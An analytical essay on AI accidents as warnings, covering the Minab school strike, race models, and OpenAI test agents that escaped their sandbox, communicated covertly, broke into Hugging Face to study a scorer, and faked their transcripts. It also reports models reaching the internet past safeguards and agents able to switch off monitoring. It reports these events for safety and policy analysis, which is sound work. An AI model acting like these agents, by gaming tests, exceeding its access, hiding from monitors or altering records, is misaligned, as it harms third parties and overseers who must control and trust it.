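All three military examples concern AI that works. When commanders see how much faster they can choose targets, or robots take casualties in place of soldiers, armed forces have an obvious reason to buy more. They might react very differently to a system that contributed to killing the wrong people.

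### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day the US-Israeli war on Iran began, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing American officials have attributed the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Almost nine months later, on 26 November, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry.

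Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). The software reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

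Calling the strike an AI accident would therefore be premature. If an old record listed the school as a military building, a human planner using the same record might have chosen the same target. The main fix would then be to update the records. If somebody warned of the mistake and nobody listened, the fix would be to ensure that such warnings can stop a strike, which, like updating the records, would not require changing the AI.

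But AI could have contributed without making an error of its own. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in 500 is wrong. At 100 strikes a day, a force would hit a wrong target about once every five days. At 1,000 a day, or about 42 an hour, it would hit two a day, even if the AI was no less accurate than the people it replaced. The extra deaths would come from the speed, which also leaves less time to check each target.

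Palantir's statement could therefore be true even if AI contributed. Kroll and colleagues stress that disasters can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. They also describe what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. When an Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the woman. An officer who approved dozens of targets an hour could be blamed in the same way.

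Outsiders can't tell whether great harm leads to correction while the evidence is secret. Chatham House similarly argues that secrecy about past nuclear weapons incidents hinders accountability and learning. Some disclosure can help. The US Air Force changed its procedures, for example by putting placards on weapons in storage, after reports in 2007 that it had mishandled six nuclear warheads.

The deaths in Minab were a sudden and deeply shocking warning, although the toll was far lower than in a mass-casualty accident as defined here. A larger toll would not have made the cause any clearer. To establish the cause, investigators need to know what the system recommended, what the officers saw and how long they had to decide.

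### Why a frightened developer might still race

Even if everybody agreed that AI had caused a disaster, developers might not slow down. In the race model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the loss from a disaster cancels out because both rivals share it. The one that first deploys artificial general intelligence is the leader, and its expected payoff is

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

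V is the value of the technology, π is the chance that it is aligned, and I is the cost of deploying it. D is each developer's loss from a disaster, and S is the follower's share of the prize. The follower expects

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower gives up nothing to deploy but suffers the disaster too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that V is 20, π is 80%, I is 8, and the winner takes everything, so S is 0. A warning shot then convinces both developers that a disaster would be twice as bad as they thought.

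| | Before the warning (D = 100) | After the warning (D = 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −12 | −32 |
| Follow | −20 | −40 |
| Advantage of deploying first | 8 | 8 |

In the model, racing begins once V exceeds 10, but deployment isn't worth its risks to the leader until V exceeds 35. Between these values, in what the paper calls the "suicide region", both developers expect to lose, yet each would rather deploy than let the other go first. After the warning, the region extends from 10 to 60.

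A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has a further reason to hurry, equal to

D × (π_self − π_rival)

which the paper calls the saviour premium. If the developer believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 75%, then at a D of 100 it will deploy once V exceeds 3.75. At a D of 200, it would deploy an AI with no commercial value at all, just to stop its rival from going first. Both developers may believe this about each other, and at least one of them must be wrong.

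These results depend on the model's assumption that if one developer waits, its rival deploys anyway, because the race is already under way. The paper contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which both sides can hold back. They found that mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first.

In the invented example, each side gets 0 if neither deploys. With D at 30, a developer whose rival is waiting expects to gain 2 by deploying, so restraint breaks down. If a warning then raises D to 100, that developer expects to lose 12 by deploying, so each will wait as long as it trusts the other to wait too. Without that trust, it will race to deploy again. A warning can therefore help a great deal when the rivals have some way to check on each other.

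The model also leaves out any safety gained by waiting, although it assumes that more research time makes AI safer. It compares leading and following at a single moment, with the same chance of alignment in both cases. Suppose instead that if one developer held back, its rival would feel less pressure and deploy later, with a 90% chance of alignment. With D at 100, the developer's expected loss would be 10 from following and 12 from leading, so it should wait. With D at 200, the losses would be 20 and 32, and this wider gap means the warning would have strengthened the case for waiting.

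Nuclear deterrence differs from the race in the model because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The more terrible a war would be, the more reason each side has to hold back. An AI developer that holds back can't count on surviving if its rival's system can destroy everyone.

The winner need not take nearly the whole prize, and the leader's costs can also change. In the example, guaranteeing the follower about 42% of the prize would stop both sides from deploying until the benefits outweighed their combined losses. A deposit of 200, which a developer would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, would do the same. The required deposit is always twice D, so it would be unaffordable for a global catastrophe, though the paper argues that a smaller deposit would still discourage some reckless deployments.

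Monitoring has a more mixed effect in the paper's account. A developer that sees its rival is years behind has no reason to rush. But if the trailing developer learns that the leader is about to deploy, it may release an unsafe system first, unless it has been promised a share of the prize.

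## What the 2026 Hugging Face break-in shows

Most of the evidence about how people respond to accidents comes from other technologies, but a serious AI accident happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to. The attack physically hurt no one, and both companies could investigate it afterwards.

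### An attack to fool a test

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off to measure the most its models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), two models took part in the break-in: GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never meant to release, which did most of the damage. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible.

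OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They divided up the work, and one agent gave the others hundreds of assignments.

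In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the models had been trying to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the codes as well. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

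Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that the company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. Five of the datasets belonged to customers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI's technical report adds that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

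The agents had extensive access to another company's systems for a weekend, but the harm was small, largely because they used that access only to look for clues about a test. An attacker with the same access could have done far more damage by destroying data or demanding a ransom.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack first, using AI to search its security records for unusual activity. It told the police. On 16 July it told the public that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not know whose system it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

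On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on the company's network. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. By then nine days had passed since the agents got into Hugging Face. The identification was quick by the standards of cybercrime, but it depended on both companies having good records and comparing them.

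Safety filters meant to prevent misuse also slowed Hugging Face's response to the attack. The company first tried to analyse the attackers' commands with leading commercial AI models, but the models' filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, ran it on its own computers, and reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

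### What the investigators could establish

The outside investigation was unusually open for an AI company, but it was small. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, far more than three people could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that the report notes any important removals.

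The agents also did extensive research into faking or deleting their own transcripts to fool the scorer. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, they made some commands look like different ones. All the faking METR saw was on a small scale, but investigators depend on these records, and the agents had learned to alter them for a reason unrelated to the investigation.

OpenAI identified four kinds of behaviour behind the break-in: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Some of this behaviour had been rewarded in training. One agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. Similar cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

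OpenAI compares this with the racing boat that circled for points. Researchers had therefore known about this type of fault for a decade and corrected many instances of it. The break-in is good evidence that a trivial failure and a serious one can share a cause. It is also evidence that people can understand a fault for years without eliminating it.

Nobody outside the company has confirmed its account of the training, because METR's investigation excluded earlier incidents there. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a fuller inquiry would need to let investigators run the models themselves, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes, which is the closest equivalent to NASA's test fires after Apollo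 1.

### Two months of signs

The break-in followed a series of smaller failures at OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet without permission | An internal team sees some of this, but the leaders who handle the July failure don't know its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
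| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts a shared software service out of action | OpenAI repairs the service, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message system | OpenAI doesn't notice until 19 July |

The July repair deleted the agents' messages as a side effect. It closed the routes the security team knew about but did not change the agents' behaviour, and they found new routes within a day of the restart. The research model had been in training while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet, so it may have learned to look for ways to do so.

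The New York Times reported on 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests (reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). Executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no new security measures.

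A fuller Chinese account of the story, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026), includes a response from OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri. He said the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that it was improving its safety practices but recognised a need to move faster, and that it had slowed some AI development. His reported response does not address the emails.

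OpenAI had monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the break-in. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

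### What the break-in changed

OpenAI's own changes are the most clearly connected to the break-in. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. On 28 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the attack had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

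In August OpenAI announced that it would monitor the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when training or testing it with tools. If a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This reverses the default in June, when the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it.

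In late September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past the new safeguards and reached the internet. A review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, and on 28 September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns. It released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

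In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent gain unauthorised internet access. Four months later, the company still had no reliable way to prevent this, even though it owned the models, the computers and the records. If AI developers release a new frontier model every three months, the next model would arrive before such a fault was fixed.

The break-in also led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to announce an investigation in September and sue OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and that the company acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had disclosed only 27. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports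 Pusateri's reply that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

The state wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from practices the state considers unlawful. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of its unfair competition law. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently, for example by the number of people OpenAI misled. But the orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties.

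A group of state attorneys general has also demanded more transparency. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the incident as beginning when OpenAI "released" an experimental model. But the company was testing the model internally, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented the break-in.

### What merely followed it

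Some events followed the break-in, but it is unclear whether it caused them. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, published a letter calling for government action. The timing suggests a connection, but people may have started organising the letter before the break-in. In November Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. The frontier AI bills in Congress also have several possible causes.

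On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Shared alerts might have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. But the call sets no deadlines, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The break-in may have added some urgency to the call, but the fact that the call came four months after the break-in is only weak evidence of that.

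The problem was not confined to OpenAI. The New York Times story mentions similar incidents disclosed by Google, Meta and Anthropic, at least one of them before the break-in. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Anthropic disclosed in April that its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher found out when the model sent an email while the researcher was having lunch in a park. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for some time, and that nobody could patch every route a creative AI might find.

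The people who investigate such an incident may not be there to handle the next one. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, and Balesni also worked on the incident. OpenAI later dismissed both, along with their colleague Wang. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they deny being the source of a leak to the press. The letter gives only their side, but if they are right about their colleagues' fear, employees will be less willing to report the next warning sign.

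### The next incident may go unreported

OpenAI disclosed the break-in to European regulators and the public. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the European Union's AI Act required a report of this incident but may not require one for future incidents.

Suppose that in July the agents had reached the internet, read a few public pages and stopped. The fault in the models and the holes in OpenAI's security would have been the same, so engineers could have learned nearly as much. But the Act mostly covers actual harm, and there would have been almost none. Agents did something similar in May, when regulators would have had the most time to respond.

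American law had a larger gap. Booth reports that no law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, and that California and New York require disclosure only if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said that the version the legislature passed would have covered the break-in, but that the governor signed a weaker one after companies including OpenAI lobbied for changes.

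The public learned about the break-in partly because the victim was another company with its own investigators. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's network, disclosure would have been almost entirely up to OpenAI. California alleges that most of OpenAI's incidents stayed private, which suggests that this discretion matters, though no court has yet examined the allegation.

### Loss of control or poor security

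One interpretation is that OpenAI lost control of its agents, and that developers should slow down until they know how to keep control. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, asked Booth what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers can't contain these. The break-in fits Nate Soares's earlier case for halting frontier development, since the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had unintentionally trained into them. Altman said that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to strengthen its defences.

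Kate Klonick disagrees, arguing in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026) that the lesson is that "self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes", not that AI went rogue. An AI company benefits if people think its models are extraordinarily powerful. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins similarly called OpenAI's announcement publicity first and an admission of fault second, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked as a contractor for OpenAI, told Booth that the environment had never been sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often physically disconnect important systems from the internet.

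Good evidence supports the security interpretation. After the break-in, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold if they ran with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. Ordinary precautions could therefore have made the attack much less likely. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, which might be enough for a break-in.

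Hype is less convincing as an explanation of the incident itself. Hugging Face described an autonomous attack before OpenAI had said anything about it, and METR's investigators later read the agents' own reasoning. Klonick wrote on 29 July, a month before those findings came out. The break-in also brought OpenAI a lawsuit and expensive delays, so it ended up being bad publicity, whatever the company hoped for in July. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Casey Newton criticised people who played the incident down. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

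Poor security explains how the agents got out, but to explain why they tried, one has to look at how OpenAI trained them. Better security is also compatible with slower development. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI tested without proper monitoring because it was in a hurry to release its models. Klonick's concern about the wrong fixes is still reasonable, given the confusion between testing and release.

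### What one survivable failure can show

This one incident proved that AI agents can cooperate to attack a company without instructions from anybody, which people could still doubt before July. It did not take a capability jump, since OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to one it had already built for public use. Smaller failures came first, as Garfinkel had expected under gradual progress, but developers did not respond to them as he had hoped.

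The incident also bears on the dispute between Hubinger and Shah about whether similar AI systems would act together. Hundreds of copies cooperated, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They were clumsy and got in each other's way, as Shah would expect of early attempts. Some recognised that the attack was wrong and withdrew, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical". So copies of a model do not always make the same choice, at least at this level of capability.

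The break-in is much weaker evidence about a system that hides its aims. These agents tried to deceive a scorer, but they wrote openly about it in their reasoning, so investigators could reconstruct their motives. They sought access and credentials useful for many purposes, as the Problem of Power-Seeking predicts, but their final aim was to pass a test. The break-in doesn't show how an AI that wanted lasting control would behave, or whether its reasoning would reveal the plan. According to Boone, the lawsuit cites a worrying October disclosure by OpenAI that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

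In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get." Cotra could be right if the next systems are better at avoiding detection, but could also be wrong, since OpenAI's models had another visible failure in September.

The number of survivable incidents also cannot show that the next one will be survivable. If each of the 80 incidents that California alleges had a 1% chance of becoming irreversible, the chance of getting through all 80 without a catastrophe would be 45%, so the record is consistent with that level of risk. This calculation assumes that every incident is equally dangerous, but later ones will involve more capable models.

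## Whether to prevent accidents, use them or act before them

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face break-in with better monitoring, and in November it released a new flagship model. But three philosophers have argued that safety measures can make things worse if they prevent failures while AI keeps getting more powerful, because the first failure that gets past them will come from a stronger system.

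### The climb argument

*AI Safety*, by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, starts with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks a bystander for chalk, which would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from falling. The bystander should keep the chalk, because the climber will break a few bones if she falls now but may die if she falls from much higher up.

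They argue that AI development may have the same structure. They define a failure of AI as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.

| Premise | The climber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | She will fall | A safety failure will happen |
| Getting worse | The higher she is likely to be when she first falls, the worse the likely outcome | The more powerful AI is likely to be when it first fails, the worse the likely outcome |
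| Comparison | Chalk raises the likely height of her first fall | Safety measures raise the likely power of AI at its first failure |
| Common decency | Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse | The same |

If all four premises are true, nobody should provide AI safety measures. Some high falls may do less damage than some low ones, depending on what is at the foot of the cliff, but it is enough for the argument if higher falls are worse on average. Cappelen and colleagues offer the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who finds its conclusion repugnant has to decide which premise to reject.

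They don't extend it to safety in general. For example, sterilising a scalpel doesn't make scalpels more dangerous in future. Maintenance checklists may have helped airlines move to larger aircraft, whose crashes kill more people, but the benefits of air travel easily outweigh that harm.

The comparison premise is also doubtful for many AI safety measures. It fits measures that let developers go on to build more powerful systems when a failure would otherwise have stopped them. Training on human feedback may be one of these, since it arguably made AI reliable enough to sell, as Sterri and Skjelbred point out in *Automation and Its Discontents*. The premise doesn't fit a pause, which postpones failure without making AI more powerful in the meantime. Monitoring can reveal a fault while systems are still weak, but if developers only patch the faults they see and carry on, it has the same effect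 as chalk.

### Replies to the argument

Safety would have to become nearly perfect to outpace the growing danger from AI. Making disasters rarer would not be enough, because AI would become more powerful during the longer wait, making the next disaster worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that near-perfect safety is possible, because every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people or devices, such as a regulator or an off switch. It would also require fine control, and difficulty can rise faster than precision. Hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye, for example, can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. A powerful system can do great damage at random, without such control. AI could help with safety research, but its ability to do harm would sometimes exceed its ability to protect, and one such period might be enough for a disaster.

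Others would limit the damage from failures, like putting a net under the climber. The philosophers do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing antivirals against a virus that an AI is about to spread, but they worry that mitigation also changes when failures happen. If damage rises increasingly steeply with a system's power, then spreading failures over a wider range of power raises the average damage even when the average power stays the same. In an invented example where damage is the square of power, a failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage. If failure becomes equally likely at power 2 and power 8, the average power is still 5, but the average damage is 34. However, if the net also halved the damage at every level, the average would be 17, and the net would be worth having. The philosophers accept a similar point about handles fixed to the cliff, which would help the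 climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell.

A third group hopes to learn from failure. A climber who breaks her ankle may change her methods, while one who only bruises it may not, so a more serious first failure could prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their reasoning applies again to each new climb. That reply seems unconvincing because it assumes that she attempts each climb as badly as the last, and learning would change that. They admit they have no conclusive argument against a stronger version, in which the first serious failure permanently ends all climbing, though they call this hope somewhat naive.

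The severity of the first failure may also be the wrong thing to worry about. In their example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and the police can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but it also saves 2,000 lives. If an AI catastrophe is coming whatever anyone does, people should prevent as many smaller disasters as they can before it. The philosophers reply that nobody can be sure the catastrophe is inevitable. A superintelligent AI might ignore people, as people mostly ignore ants, or the destruction of the village might prompt the town to protect itself. They add that AI that seems safe could attract more money and so bring the catastrophe sooner.

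### Whether failure is certain

It is easier to be certain that an AI accident will eventually kill 10,000 people than that one will cause extinction. Even a small risk becomes a near-certainty if it stays constant for long enough. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such accident in 500 years is more than 99%. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance of ever having one would be only about 18%. Whether failure is certain therefore depends on whether safety keeps improving faster than danger grows, which optimists and pessimists already disagree about.

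Two of the three philosophers also co-wrote *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026), which treats the worst outcomes as far from certain and describes four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If powerful systems do appear, their goals might give them no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail. If each has a 10% chance of working when the others have failed, the chance of destruction is about 66%. It falls to about 6% if each has a 50% chance, and to one in ten thousand if each has a 90% chance.

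These figures cover extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy over thousands of years. They don't contradict the certainty premise, since an accident that kills 10,000 people is much more likely than any of these outcomes. But even the pessimist's estimate leaves a one-in-three chance that humanity avoids all three, and safety measures might improve that chance.

Without certainty, the decision depends on two effects. Suppose a safety measure would prevent an accident that kills 10,000 people. Let s be the proportion by which the measure also cuts the later risk of extinction, and r the proportion by which people's response to the accident would have cut it. If r is zero, the measure is clearly worth having. But if the later risk is 10% and r is 1%, the response would lower the risk to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, that saves eight million lives on average, far more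 than the accident would cost. A measure with an s of 1% would save just as many and also prevent the 10,000 deaths. In practice, then, the measure is better if

s ≥ r

The climb argument in effect assumes that s is zero or negative. The evidence suggests that r and s could both be small. Governments did little about risky laboratory research after COVID-19, which is a reason to expect a low r. A new OpenAI model got past the company's safeguards about two months after the break-in, so s may also be low, at least for repairs of that kind.

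### Accident leveraging

People could try to raise r by preparing to make better use of accidents. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne propose this as a route to a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Such a ban is hard to achieve because governments don't agree that AI threatens humanity's survival, powerful AI is very profitable, and a country that stops alone falls behind rivals that continue. An accident might persuade governments of the danger and give them something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused it.

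To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be clearly caused by an AI system and have no easy technical fix. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. As an invented example, an accident with an 80% chance of happening and a 1% chance of then causing a ban adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a ban. A much larger one with a 2% chance of happening and a 50% chance of then causing a ban adds 1 point, only slightly more.

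A scenario in their paper shows how preventing accidents might do harm. An AI system is about to destroy a small city when a safety technology stops it. Since the city survives, nobody intervenes in AI development. Later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that much safety research has a hidden downside, because it lowers the chance of a ban.

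They recommend what they call accident leveraging, which means working to make an accident or near miss more likely to lead to a ban. They do not conclude that people should let any particular accident happen, because preventing it may hardly affect the chance of a ban and would spare its victims. Their historical evidence that accidents stop technologies is mixed. They credit the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and no country has banned them for it. They also concede that none of their examples held a technology back for a thousand years, the sort of period they have in mind.

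### Objections to using accidents

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to adopt a strategy that makes serious accidents much more likely in pursuit of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their proposal does not support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They say that sense applies mainly when someone who would ordinarily be expected to help knows that they could have prevented the harm. In a looser sense, everybody allows accidents, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them.

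The reply is convincing for someone who drafts a law and waits, but less so for one of the proposal's own consequences. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare licensing, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a product, with liability, in which it pays for harm afterwards. They suggest that people who take leveraging seriously may have reason to support liability because it is less likely to prevent accidents. An official who chose liability for that reason would ordinarily be expected to protect the public, and would know that licensing could have saved some of the victims. That official closely resembles Vredenburgh's regulator, who demands weak safety measures in the hope that an accident will win support for a ban.

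Accidents are also ambiguous. If an AI system kills a few people, the companies that profit from it can call it a glitch and promise a fix. If it nearly kills everyone, people may no longer be able to control the technology. Sterri and Skjelbred think the biggest problem is that a treacherous turn might come with no serious warning, in which case leveraging accidents would achieve nothing. This is a good objection to relying on accidents alone, but it doesn't show that preparing for them is a waste, since warnings have already come from systems too weak or too careless to hide what they were doing.

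Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also be poor advocates for safety afterwards. Faking an accident, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention but do not recommend, would be worse, because anyone who found out would have reason to doubt the next real one.

Sterri and Skjelbred would prefer to use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and labour movements have far more members than AI safety groups. But their strategy might require campaigners to support faster automation at first, since people who lose their jobs slowly are less likely to organise. They acknowledge that this could strengthen authoritarian parties or leave more skilled people willing to misuse AI.

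Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation. The English Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country does little to change policy in another, and the more an economy depends on AI, the harder AI is to give up. Waiting for unemployment to prompt action therefore has some of the same faults as waiting for an accident. The harm has to come first, and it may come too late or lead to the wrong response.

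### Policies that do not wait for harm

People can learn from near misses and campaign on them without anyone having died, which avoids much of the ethical problem. Other policies need no failure at all, but each addresses only one way that warnings can go wrong, so no single policy is enough.

| Policy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller steps between systems | A jump past the whole warning range | Small steps that follow one another too quickly |
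| More frequent evaluation | A dangerous ability that appears between tests | Systems that recognise tests and behave well in them |
| Near-miss reporting | A failure that one team sees and others never hear about | Failures that nobody notices |
| Responses drafted in advance | A correction that comes too late or fixes the wrong thing | Accidents that nobody planned for |
| Approval before release | A product whose first public failure could kill thousands | Harm during training and internal use |

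In the model of jump size, cutting each step from 8 units to 2 removes the chance that the first visible failure comes from a system able to kill thousands. A developer could take smaller steps by limiting how much computing power it adds between models, or by gradually giving a new model access to tools and networks. It would have to use each version long enough to see how it fails, because an intermediate version that is saved but never run doesn't provide a warning.

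Evaluations need to cover systems that are still internal to a company, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed five principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They are risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators based inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier AI development. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The evaluators inside companies would have roughly the same access as employees, so they could check whether safeguards worked as each company described.

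Near-miss reporting works best if people can report a mistake without being punished for it. American pilots, for example, can report their errors confidentially to NASA, which has no power to take away their licences. An equivalent for AI would let engineers report to a body outside their company. The duty to report would also have to depend on what a system tried to do, not only on the damage. Amodei wants companies to disclose serious incidents publicly, but an agent that gained unauthorised internet access and did nothing with it might not qualify as serious. That is roughly what happened at OpenAI in May. He also praised a White House effort to set up a reporting hotline with China, which would be a step towards sharing incidents between governments.

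Drafting a response in advance lets people act sooner, because they don't have to invent a policy in the middle of a crisis. It can also keep them from using the crisis to carry out an unrelated plan. A useful draft would name the event, the action and the condition for ending the action. For instance, it could require a developer whose agent enters another organisation's network without permission to stop every copy of the model within an hour, and to restart them only after outside investigators have reproduced the failure and tested the repair. OpenAI's rule for pausing an activity after a severe alert is of this type, though the company wrote it only after the break-in. Accident leveraging also needs drafts, so its supporters and critics could work on them together.

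Requiring approval before release makes the developer show that a model is safe, as American law has required of makers of new drugs since the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Unlike liability, it can work against an irreversible catastrophe, because it takes effect before the harm. It still depends on tests that find the danger, and on nobody stealing or misusing the model before it is licensed.

### Anthropic's delay

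On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no incident prompted the decision, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It is a rare example of a leading developer slowing down before an accident of its own forced it to.

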